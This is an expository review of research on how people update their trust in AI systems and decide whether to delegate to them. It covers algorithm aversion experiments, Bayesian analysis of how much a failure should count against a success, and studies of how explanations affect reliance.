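In the model, someone assigns easy and hard tasks to either people or an AI. She knows how well people do on each kind and wants as many successes as possible. She attributes the AI's results to a single level of ability. The researchers looked for stable choices, ones whose results, as she interprets them, support making the same choice again.

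They proved three things about such a person:

- Giving the AI nothing is always stable.
- Giving it only one kind of task is never stable, apart from an exact tie.
- Giving it everything is stable if its two success rates, taken together, are high enough compared with people's. A strong result on one kind of task can make up for a weak one on the other.

The proof depends on her assuming that the AI has a single level of ability across both kinds of task. If its results on one kind suggest that it is more able than people, she concludes that it must also be better at the other kind, and delegates both. If they suggest that it is less able, she delegates neither.

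An example with the success rates from their experiment shows how this goes wrong. People get 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 66 percent of both, so the best plan is to give the AI only the hard problems. The table shows what a person would conclude from each plan if she saw plenty of results and interpreted them with the simplest model from item response theory. In that model, a single number for ability shifts the odds of success equally on all problems.

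| Problems given to the AI | Right answers in 20 (10 easy, 10 hard) | What she expects of the AI on easy and hard problems | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | Whatever she thought before | Still gives it none |
| Easy only | 8.9 | 66% and 14% | Gives it none |
| Hard only | 14.4 | 96% and 66% | Gives it all |
| All | 13.2 | 90% and 42% | Still gives it all |

The last row is the most surprising, because she sees the AI solve only 66 percent of the easy problems and still expects 90 percent. She assumes it must do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so she can't explain equal results on both. She settles for an estimate of its ability that predicts the right total, 132 successes in 200, and attributes the mismatch to chance.

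By contrast, a person who never delegates has no results to explain, so she can go on believing that the AI is hopeless even if it is better than people at everything. This is also the worse trap in the example, with 10.1 right answers instead of 14.4. She could escape by trying the AI occasionally, or by happening to see a success she hadn't asked for, as the radiologist did with the first scan. Dreyfuss and Raux also show that if the AI improves over time, someone who projects fully starts using it too late and then uses it for too much.

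To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard, with the same success rates as in the example. For each problem, participants chose the AI or a randomly selected person and earned three cents if the answer was right. They learned whether their choice had led to a right answer, but not how the other would have done. At the end, they chose once more, for larger rewards, who would solve ten problems of each kind. Participants never chose between the AI and themselves, so neither self-confidence nor a wish for control could influence their choices as they usually do.

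The researchers varied how human the AI seemed, expecting people to project less onto a less human-like machine. One group met "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out sample answers. The other group read about a "black box". In the final choice, 34 percent of the Morgan group gave the AI everything, compared with 15 percent of the black box group. In the Morgan group, 55 percent made the best choice, compared with 73 percent in the black box group.

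This was the second run of the experiment, and it had only 117 participants. In the first run, with 309, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so for the second run they labelled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results, and the increase in best choices in the second run was only just statistically significant. The drop in the share who gave the AI everything is more convincing because it appeared in both runs.

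It is less certain that projection caused the difference in full adoption. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start, and people in that group gave the AI fewer problems during the 60 rounds. The difference remained when the researchers took the initial expectations into account. In the Morgan group, people who thought better of the AI on easy problems also tended to think better of it on hard ones. In the black-box group, this link had disappeared by the end, as we would expect if people were projecting less.

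Most participants avoided the all-or-nothing outcome even with Morgan, so few of them could have projected as fully as the theorem assumes. Some who gave the AI everything may just have seen misleading results. If a participant assigned 15 easy problems to the AI and 15 to people, the AI would do better than the people by luck about one time in six.

### Staying and switching

An AI's results matter less to later choices if people settle into a habit of delegating or refusing. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer studied this by letting people choose between lotteries themselves or leave the choice to an algorithm. Most were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Fewer were willing to delegate to one that tried to predict what they would have chosen. In both cases, people tended to stick with their first decision about whether to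 delegate in later rounds.

After a round that paid nothing, people became more likely to abandon the algorithm that predicted their preferences, but not the one that maximised the average payoff. Staying with the second algorithm makes sense, because a good bet can lose, so one loss is weak evidence that the bet was unwise. Likewise, a lottery win or a lucky share purchase is much weaker evidence of an AI's skill than a biopsy that confirms its answer.

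Persistence also appears when people see the AI's answer before deciding whether to follow it. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had 245 people accept or reject an AI's predictions of whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gained 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one. The researchers compared several models of these decisions. In one, people weigh costs and benefits. Rejecting a yes-or-no prediction means giving the opposite answer, so a larger penalty increases the better option's advantage without changing which option is better.

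Another model predicted the decisions better. It assumes that people move between low, medium and high levels of trust, which the researchers inferred from behaviour rather than a questionnaire. People changed level less often when the penalty was high. Correct advice mainly kept them from dropping a level. For example, people at the high level who had followed the AI's advice were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice had been right than if it had been wrong. Correct advice made people slightly more likely to move up a level only if they had rejected it. If delegation works the same way, a success will do more to retain existing users than to attract new ones.

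People can also keep delegating without any confirmed success. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) quotes a participant as saying, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." Participants who were more comfortable delegating before the session were much more confident in their results afterward (correlation 0.68), but their graded work was no more complete or valid. If they took that confidence as a sign of success, they would have had a reason to delegate again even though their work was no better than other participants'.

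The best evidence on experts comes from quiz tournaments. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) followed 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team chose two AI teammates per round from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, an AI could answer for the team before any player had seen its answer. An early wrong answer lost the team points and shut it out of the question. Between questions, a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it unmuted was a decision to delegate.

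An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team left it unmuted. Teams also muted up to 30 percent more often on topics where the AIs tended to struggle, such as music. Teams could be quick to mute an AI after a bad answer. One asked to do so immediately after its AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

The teams began with no information about the AIs, which played under nicknames, but they learned from these results. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams picked AIs came to match the AIs' scoring closely, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on throughout.

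Their timing was worse. Only 9 percent of the mutings came at the best moment, while 73 percent came too late and 18 percent too early. Gor and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to judge an AI in real time, but they defined the best moment using every later question and answer. A team with good reason to trust its AI has to see some mistakes before it has good reason to mute it, so even a perfect learner would often be late by this standard. The early mutings came almost ten questions too soon on average, and they left teams with less evidence of whether the AI had recovered. Teams still saw its suggestions in another part of the game, so muting was less of a trap than never delegating is in Dreyfuss and Raux's model.

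The tournaments show that experts respond to a record of recent results, but they don't isolate the effect of one success. An AI also stayed on unless the team acted, so teams may have kept delegating partly out of inertia.

### Saying that one would delegate

Few studies observe real delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that only a small share of the more than 100 experiments in a 2024 review of human-AI work involved handing over decisions in a structured way. Much of the other research relies on surveys and hypothetical scenarios, and *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) points out that the preferences people state in them may not match what they do when a decision comes up.

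In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked people about their intentions right after they had seen an AI's work. The 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each watched seven short videos and inspected answers to a question about each one. They then rated their trust and said what they would do with a similar task in future. They chose to delegate fully in 12 percent of cases, to use the AI but verify its output in 59 percent, and to reject its help in 29 percent.

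Trust and intended delegation were strongly associated. When a participant's trust was one point above her own average on the five-point scale, the odds that she would choose an option that delegated more to the AI were about 15 times as high. She gave both answers on the same page, though, which probably made them more consistent. Even when trust was high, participants wanted to keep control 79 percent of the time. This caution fits the earlier example about checking, where keeping control makes sense for anyone who finds checking easy and thinks the AI is right less than about nine times in ten.

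Participants also became more willing to delegate as the session went on. The odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by 22 percent with each video, more than tripling between the first and the last, while trust showed no such trend. Chiatti and colleagues can't say whether this reflects learning, familiarity or fatigue. The choice had no consequences, so a tired participant could choose full delegation without risk.

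Experience with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, may make people more willing to delegate to them, even when the agents sometimes fail. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a given kind of failure said they were more willing to delegate in future than people who had only read a description of it. But people who delegate a lot also run into more failures, so their willingness may have come first.

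A successful result doesn't always make people want to give an agent the same freedom again. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students were told to use it, so the study shows how they felt about delegating, not whether they would have chosen to. After the agent found a payment deadline in a folder of documents, they rated its success at 4.8 out of 5 and their wish for it to ask before acting at 2.9. After it wrote and sent an email to a professor, they rated its success at 3.7 and their wish to be asked at 4.7.

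Even when the students thought the agent had done well, they were unhappy that it had acted without their approval. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". All 20 students mentioned that the agent sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so doubts about quality may have contributed. But the students were far less worried when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, although a mistake there could have lowered their grade. They could still look at the file before handing it in, whereas the email had already gone to the professor.

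## Whether a failure counts for more than a success

The radiologist's system will sooner or later get a scan wrong. A failure often should lower trust more than a success raises it, so to show a bias, an experiment has to find a difference larger than the correct one. Many researchers think that people overreact to an AI's errors, losing more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, write that people give automated systems' errors too much weight and so use those systems too little.

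### How much more a failure should count

Suppose the radiologist expects the system to be right 80 percent of the time, with a prior strength of ten. By the Beta-binomial update, a success raises her expectation to 82 percent and a failure lowers it to 73. The failure moves it 7.3 points and the success 1.8, so the failure counts four times as much. For any prior expectation m,

fall after a failure / rise after a success = m / (1 − m)

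How much a failure counts relative to a success doesn't depend on how firmly a person holds their opinion of the AI, because the strength of the prior cancels out of the ratio. If they expect the AI to succeed 50 percent of the time, the two results count equally. At 90 percent, a failure counts nine times as much as a success, and at 20 percent, a success counts four times as much as a failure.

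The ratio holds outside the Beta-binomial model too, because a prior always equals the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the radiologist thinks a success is four times as likely as a failure, a success has to move her a quarter as far as a failure would. Otherwise she could predict which way her own opinion will drift. The same applies when she uses one kind of scan to make predictions about another. If she was 95 percent sure that the system would spot an obvious tumour, a miss should lower her estimate for faint tumours 19 times as much as a correct detection would have raised it.

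A failure therefore lowers trust more when expectations are high. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people believed algorithms performed almost perfectly, lost trust in them quickly after errors, and excused the same mistakes in people. Suppose someone expects 95 percent from a machine and 70 percent from a colleague, with a prior strength of ten for each. One failure should lower the expectation by 8.6 points for the machine and 6.4 for the colleague, while one success should raise it by 0.5 and 2.7 points respectively.

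Choices can look even more lopsided than beliefs. Suppose the radiologist reads 75 percent of scans correctly herself. She should delegate to the AI when she estimates its accuracy at 80 percent, keep delegating if a success raises her estimate to 82 percent, and stop if a failure lowers it to 73 percent. An observer who saw only her choices would think that she ignored the success and overreacted to the failure, even though she updated her estimate correctly.

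### The original experiments on algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied it in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results. Another made 15 predictions and learned the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Participants then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

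Two online experiments used the same design but a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. In another experiment, people chose between the model and a different participant. In the remaining experiment, all the participants saw both the model's results and their own.

In every experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was more accurate than people. Four of the experiments varied whether people saw the model's results, and in all four, those who saw them chose the model less often than those who didn't. Even people who saw both the model's and a human's results chose the model less often, although 83 percent of them had seen it do better. Seeing a human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. The team concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

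These experiments do not test the ratio, because no group saw only successes and the researchers did not ask participants what they expected beforehand. The control groups show roughly what the others would have expected. The table compares their estimates with those of people who had seen one forecaster's results. The last column shows how much smaller the error was among people who had seen results, as a share of the control groups' error.

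| Forecaster and measure | Estimate without results | Estimate after results | Truth | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, students, first experiment | 47% | 28% | 18% | 64% |
| Oneself, students, first experiment | 37% | 27% | 14% | 42% |
| Model, students, later experiment | 53% | 38% | 18% | 44% |
| Another participant, students | 45% | 37% | 14% | 27% |
| Model, states ranked perfectly out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 62% |
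| Oneself, states ranked perfectly out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 57% |

People expected far too much of the model at first, and even those who had seen its results still overrated it. In the student data, people learned faster about the model than about the human forecaster. A Bayesian would too if her prior about an unfamiliar model were weaker than her prior about people. The figures in the first experiment correspond to a prior strength of about 9 for the model and 20 for oneself. These group averages give no sign of overreaction, though they can't show that any individual updated coherently.

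These beliefs also explain some of the choices. In the first experiment, people who had seen only the model's results expected it to be close enough 28 percent of the time. They expected to be close enough themselves 33 percent of the time, because they hadn't seen their own errors. Given those beliefs, they were right to choose themselves. They had initially overestimated both the model and themselves, and seeing the model's results corrected only their estimate of the model.

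The choices of people who saw both sets of results are harder to defend. In the first experiment, they put the model at 37 percent and themselves at 32, yet they were among the least likely to choose the model. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model's results.

In the larger airline experiment, some participants expected the model to make a larger number of perfect predictions than they would. Of these, 63 percent chose the model if they hadn't seen its results and 55 percent if they had. Part of that gap may reflect a difference in belief, since people who had seen the results probably expected the model to have a smaller advantage. But the evidence that these participants chose irrationally is stronger than the evidence that they updated irrationally.

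### Later tests of the claim

If people are comparing two records, their aversion should depend on how large the errors are. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports a series of experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error became smaller or the human's became larger. The original results also fit this. The correlation between seeing both records and rejecting the model, calculated from the published test statistics, was 0.38 in the first experiment with students, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline experiments, where the model's error was about half as large as people's.

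People also react to how obvious an error is. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Participants avoided a predictive model and a language model more after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. They responded similarly to another person's blatant mistakes. One experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion found in that study.

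The ratio predicts a strong reaction to blatant mistakes, because people are nearly certain that a competent forecaster won't make them. Whether the participants overreacted depends on how certain they were beforehand, which their choices alone can't show.

Other researchers have kept the error the same and changed who made it. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, with 1,199 participants in two studies, found a bias against the algorithm when people were the conventional decision-makers. This is better evidence of a double standard than a comparison of different errors. But participants may have expected more of the algorithm to begin with, in which case the same error should have reduced their trust in it more.

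An AI's errors on one task can even increase people's reliance on it for another. Erlei and colleagues had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed, or delegate the predictions to an AI. Participants had a simple rule for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people delegated the easy crop less, although the AI's predictions for it were as good as possible. When it made systematic errors on the easy crop, they tended to delegate the hard crop more. If people generally punished errors, they would have delegated less in both cases.

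Biswas and colleagues provide the fairest available test of the ratio because they recorded each person's expectation before every result. The surprise in a result is its distance from that expectation, which is m after a failure and 1 − m after a success. The ratio m/(1 − m) therefore implies that people should react equally to equally surprising results. They nearly did. In the reanalysis described earlier, the odds that a person's estimate changed were only 12 percent lower after a success than after an equally surprising failure. If 33 percent of estimates changed after failures, about 30 percent would change after equally surprising successes.

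Biswas and colleagues point out that even this small difference could come from rounding, or from estimates already near the top of the scale, rather than from a bias. The test also covers only whether people changed their estimates, not by how much. The good-and-bad-news learning model fits well, but this doesn't show that failures count for more, because the model allows either kind of news to have the larger effect.

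Li and Steyvers found a clear asymmetry in the opposite direction for one of their AIs, which was underconfident: it was right more often than its stated confidence implied. With this AI, people's general expectation had a learning rate of 0.51 after a correct answer and 0.14 after an error, so a success moved it more than three times as far as an equally surprising error. The researchers explain that correct answers reveal the most about an AI that understates its confidence. They estimated these rates by fitting a model to people's judgements, without asking people for their priors.

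Reviews disagree about how common aversion is. Erlei and colleagues describe the original finding as remarkably resilient across many contexts, while Irlenbusch concludes that the economic experiments show neither simple aversion nor simple appreciation. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a small average resistance to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It argues that this resistance often results from how researchers study it. According to *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), whether people prefer AI depends on how capable they think it is and whether they think the task needs personal treatment.

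These reviews pool attitudes to AI in general, including those of people who hadn't seen it fail, so they can't show how the effect of a failure compares with that of a success. An experiment would also have to separate low expectations of algorithms from a dislike of choosing them, as *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) is designed to do.

### When the failure comes first

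Erlei and colleagues cite several studies in which people reacted more strongly to early errors than to later ones. Reacting this way can also be correct. Suppose the radiologist starts at 80 percent with a prior strength of ten, and the system gets four of five scans right. She ends at 80 percent whatever the order, but a failure on the first scan lowers her expectation by 7.3 points, while a failure on the last lowers it by 5.7, because the four successes have already raised it to 86 percent.

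Her average expectation over the five scans still depends on the order. It is about 77 percent if the failure comes first and 83 percent if it comes last. A study that averages trust over a whole session will therefore show lower trust when errors come early, even if everyone updates perfectly. To show that first impressions distort judgement, researchers have to compare people's trust at the end, after the same number of successes and failures.

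In 2020 Mahsan Nourani, Joanie King and Eric Ragan kept an image classifier's accuracy constant and varied whether its errors came early or late. Early errors lowered trust throughout the session among people who knew the subject well. Novices relied on the system too much because they had trouble recognising its errors, and the errors they missed could hardly give them a bad first impression.

In 2021, Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues followed 201 people through three sessions in one week as they searched for housing with a system that gave accurate or inaccurate advice. They also found that first impressions strongly influenced trust. Both studies relied on trust ratings, which have no Bayesian benchmark.

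The belief data suggest only a modest early effect. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 36 to 37 percent of estimates changed on each of the first three trials and about 29 to 33 percent on later ones. Estimates should settle as evidence accumulates, but the researchers warn that the order of results and people's changing expectations may also have contributed. The students studied by Strickland and colleagues responded mainly to the latest results, so they would judge an AI more harshly if its failure came last.

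An early failure can also have a lasting effect if it makes the radiologist stop using the system and so miss its later successes.

### Strange mistakes and understandable ones

So far every failure has counted as zero, but people also consider what kind of mistake the AI made. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and displays its answer. Sometimes it picks the wrong one. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

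The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers. Parents rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way. Five pairs matched on usefulness but differed clearly on the second rating.

In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each saw Dewey give three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that were understandable by human standards, and half saw strange ones. After each answer, participants rated their trust in Dewey and estimated the chance that it would answer a random parenting question correctly, with a bonus for accurate estimates.

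The strange answers lowered belief 80 percent more than the understandable ones did, and trust 75 percent more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot was the choice of 39 percent of those who had seen strange answers and 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

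The Beta-binomial model uses only the number of successes and failures. Both groups saw three successes and two failures, so under this model the failures should have lowered their trust equally. But if poor chatbots make strange mistakes more often than good ones do, a strange mistake is stronger evidence of a poor chatbot, and a larger drop in trust is correct.

This assumption is sensible when applied to people, since an adviser who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food is probably not paying attention. But Dewey's mistakes came from matching text, and users rated most of its answers very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux see the result as human projection, but they decline to call projection an error, because a user who knows little about an AI may have no better guide than how people behave.

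Unlike most studies of algorithm aversion, the experiment measured belief just before the failures. But it did not measure how firmly people held their prior beliefs, and the successes always came first, so it can't show whether people gave a failure too much weight compared with a success. It does show that two equally useless answers can have very different effects.

### Telling people why an AI errs

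If people judge an AI by the kind of mistake it makes, explaining the mistake might change how they react. The best-known evidence is from 2003, when Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid. Participants trusted the aid at first but came to distrust it after seeing it make errors, even when it was reliable. Those who learned why it might err, for example because a shadow can look like a human figure, trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

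Knowing the reason for an error can justify renewed reliance if it shows which cases the error affects. Suppose the radiologist's system is right on 80 percent of all scans but misreads every scan with an old scar, and one scan in ten has a scar. It must then be right on 89 percent of the others. Once she learns that a scar caused the failure, she should expect the system to be right 89 percent of the time on scans without scars and wrong on scans with them. If she can't see scars herself, knowing the reason doesn't help her decide which scans to trust the system on. Dzindolet's participants seem to have treated the explanation partly as an excuse, since it also raised their reliance on aids that were not good enough.

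In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) include a system's possible mistakes among the things users have to understand before an explanation can persuade them. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they think algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn reduced this aversion.

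That assumption affects how much a failure should count, because a failure is weaker evidence about the next case if the forecaster will correct the fault. Participants in the original aversion experiments also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. But people showed little sign of learning in the first experiment, where their average error was about 27 percentiles in both the practice predictions and the paid ones.

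Attempts to reduce aversion have had modest success. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 89 results from 32 experiments on various remedies and finds an average effect of 0.23. Erlei and colleagues cite several studies in which giving people some control over an algorithm's output helped. But Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that letting people customise a decision aid made no significant difference to their trust, and that experience with the aid lowered it.

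Reducing aversion also does not necessarily improve judgement. The participants who had seen the statistical model's results still overrated it, so raising their opinion of it would have made that opinion less accurate, even if it led them to the better choice.

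## What an explanation adds to a success

Knowing why an AI failed can show which other cases the fault affects, and knowing why it succeeded can be just as useful. Suppose again that the radiologist's system is equally likely to respond to the lesion or to an irrelevant marker. This time, only her hospital uses the marker, which it puts on the scans of its sickest patients. A system that responds to the lesion is right 90 percent of the time at any hospital, while one that responds to the marker is right 90 percent of the time at hers and 50 percent elsewhere. She is about to move to another hospital that uses the same system, where she expects it to be right 70 percent of the time.

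As before, successes at her present hospital can't tell the two apart, so even hundreds of them should leave her at 70 percent. A true explanation would move her to 90 or to 50. An explanation that names the right method only 80 percent of the time would move her to 82 or to 58:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58

Either way, the two possible results average 70, as Bayes' rule requires. An explanation is therefore useful when it separates cases that deserve more trust from those that deserve less. If the system produced a convincing story about the lesion whichever method it used, the story might impress her, but her estimate should stay at 70.

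How useful the explanation is depends on what she would do with it. Suppose she will read 75 percent of scans correctly herself at the new hospital. Without an explanation, she estimates that the system will read 70 percent correctly, so she keeps all the scans. With a true explanation, she delegates them if the system responds to the lesion and keeps them if it doesn't, so she can expect 82.5 percent to be read correctly. With the explanation that is right 80 percent of the time, she can expect 78.5 percent. If it were right less than 62.5 percent of the time, it could never raise her estimate for the system above 75 percent, and she could ignore it. At her present hospital, even a true explanation wouldn't change this choice, because the system is right 90 percent of the time whether or not it responds to the lesion.

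An explanation can also help her judge an answer she has already seen. If the system highlights the marker on today's scan, she has a reason to look again before she accepts the result. Most experiments on explanations test whether they help people use an answer they have already seen, and few test what people expect of the AI on a new case.

### What people assume without an explanation

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that, without an explanation, people expect an AI to decide as they would themselves. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given.

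The theory covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's decision. A person tries to guess which label the AI gave an image. She starts with the probability she would give each label without a map, then multiplies it by a factor that grows with the similarity between the AI's map and the map she would draw to justify that label:

new probability of a label ∝ old probability × exp(λ × similarity)

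The symbol ∝ means that the person rescales the results so that they add up to one, and λ sets how much the similarity matters. One image in the study could show a toaster or a quill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 70 percent sure the AI chose "toaster". The highlighted area has a similarity of 0.3 to the area she would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the area she would mark for a quill. If λ is 4, she should now be 76 percent sure the AI chose "quill".

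To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 images with two possible labels each and asked which label the AI had chosen. Forty-one people saw only the images, and another 46 also saw saliency maps. Other participants outlined the parts of each image that they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers used these outlines as the human maps for the comparison.

Without maps, 73 percent of people's guesses were that the AI had chosen the correct label. It had done so for only 30 of the 89 images, because the researchers had deliberately included many of its mistakes. Maps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate for the images the AI had got wrong, but about 3 points less accurate for those it had got right. A strange-looking map is often a sign of a mistake, but the AI sometimes relied on odd parts of an image and still chose the correct label.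 Maps made guesses less accurate for 33 of the images.

The theory's predictions for individual images correlated strongly with the answers of the people who saw maps (0.86). Part of that correlation comes from the starting probabilities, which the researchers took from the other group's answers to the same images. The full theory, which adds the comparison of maps, predicted the answers better than the starting probabilities alone.

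The evidence that people expect the AI to decide as *they* would is weaker. These images were easy for people, so someone who only expected the AI to be right would have given the same answers. Images that people tend to misjudge would distinguish the two expectations, because people who expect the AI to share their judgment should predict that it will give the same wrong answers they do.

People were guessing what the AI had done, without seeing its answer. But each map came from the same image they were guessing about, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation of one answer helps people predict the next. The theory does suggest why an unexplained success can mislead the radiologist. She would have circled the lesion, so she assumes the system found it too. A map that highlighted the marker would look nothing like the one she would have drawn, and should change her mind.

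### Reasons or results

The hospital could show the radiologist more of the system's results instead of an explanation. Ahn and colleagues compared these approaches in their speed-dating experiment, which they ran with 800 people and again with 711. Participants saw predictions from a model that was right about 79 percent of the time, and could then revise their own estimates.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, either in general or for that couple. In each group, some participants learned after each prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date.

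Learning the outcomes raised the weight people gave to the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, which wasn't reliably different from zero. Ahn and colleagues suggest that people judge other people by their intentions but machines by their results. Another, simpler reason is that only the outcomes showed participants how accurate the model was. Someone who learns that the model weights attractiveness heavily still doesn't know whether it is right 60 or 80 percent of the time.

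Ahn and colleagues found no sign that the outcomes had a larger effect on people who also saw a chart, as they should have if explanations helped people learn from an AI's successes. But their estimates were imprecise. In the first experiment, the general chart could have increased the effect of the outcomes by half without the researchers detecting it. They also cite an experiment by Kahr and colleagues in which human-like explanations had no effect on trust by themselves but raised trust in a highly accurate model. Explanations may therefore increase trust in an AI with a good record, even if they can't make up for the lack of one.

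Learning the outcomes had a mixed effect on how well people used the advice. People who learned them adjusted past the model's prediction 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people who didn't, and moved away from it 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent. Their errors fell clearly only in the first experiment.

These figures describe how far people moved towards a prediction they could see. A further analysis by Ahn and colleagues comes closer to showing how a success affects the next case. It looked at how people's use of the model's advice for one couple depended on what had happened with the previous couple. People who had followed the model when their own first guess was better gave its next prediction less weight. The same equation implies that people gave the next prediction more weight when following the model had helped. But the equation assumes that gains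 and losses have equal and opposite effects, so it can't show that people responded to both. The analysis also combined people who saw charts with people who didn't.

### Reasons that sound equally good for wrong answers

Explanations written by language models are more persuasive than bar charts, which can be a problem. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students to choose the right medication in 15 cases. For each case, the students spread 100 percentage points over five options, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and then revised their answer. Half the students also saw the medical reasoning behind the advice. The AI was right 73.4 percent of the time, and the students had got 61.7 percent of similar questions right without it.

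Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox and emphasize the harm, but the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, so on average the explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points. This average gain doesn't show that students could use the reasoning to tell good advice from bad, because explanations that simply make people follow an AI more often would also help whenever the AI is usually better than the people it advises.

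The researchers argue that the reasoning was equally fluent whether the advice was right or wrong. If so, its fluency should not have changed anyone's mind, just like the story about the lesion that comes with both kinds of system. A student who knew enough could still have used the content of the reasoning to find a flaw in it. But explanations made the students change their answers more after wrong advice than after right advice, and made them more certain even when the AI was wrong.

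Explanations slightly lowered overall accuracy among students who were competent but unsure of themselves. They raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 when it was wrong, a net loss of about 0.7 points at the AI's actual success rate. Wrong advice could hurt these students more because they would often have chosen the right medication themselves.

Khanna and colleagues used students' revisions to their answers to calculate how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. When the AI explained its answers, students acted as if it was 88 percent accurate in the cases where it was right and 79 percent accurate in the cases where it was wrong. Both figures are higher than its real accuracy of 73 percent. But explanations raised the calculated accuracy by only 4.3 points, so most of the excess was there without them.

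The study also measured what students expected from the advice before they saw it. In each case, they predicted how much more concentrated on a few options their answer would become. Students who got explanations expected to learn 3.3 points more from the AI. Most studies don't measure expectations about future advice. But this measure concerns how sure the students thought they would become, not how likely the AI was to be right, and a persuasive adviser can make people surer without being right more often.

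A field experiment found a similar effect on people screening real proposals. MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose, was deciding which entries to a global health challenge should advance to the next round. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 entries. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

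Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than screeners who worked alone. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, such as how promising the idea was, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. When the grounds were objective, the rationale made no significant difference. The pattern was the same for experts and volunteers.

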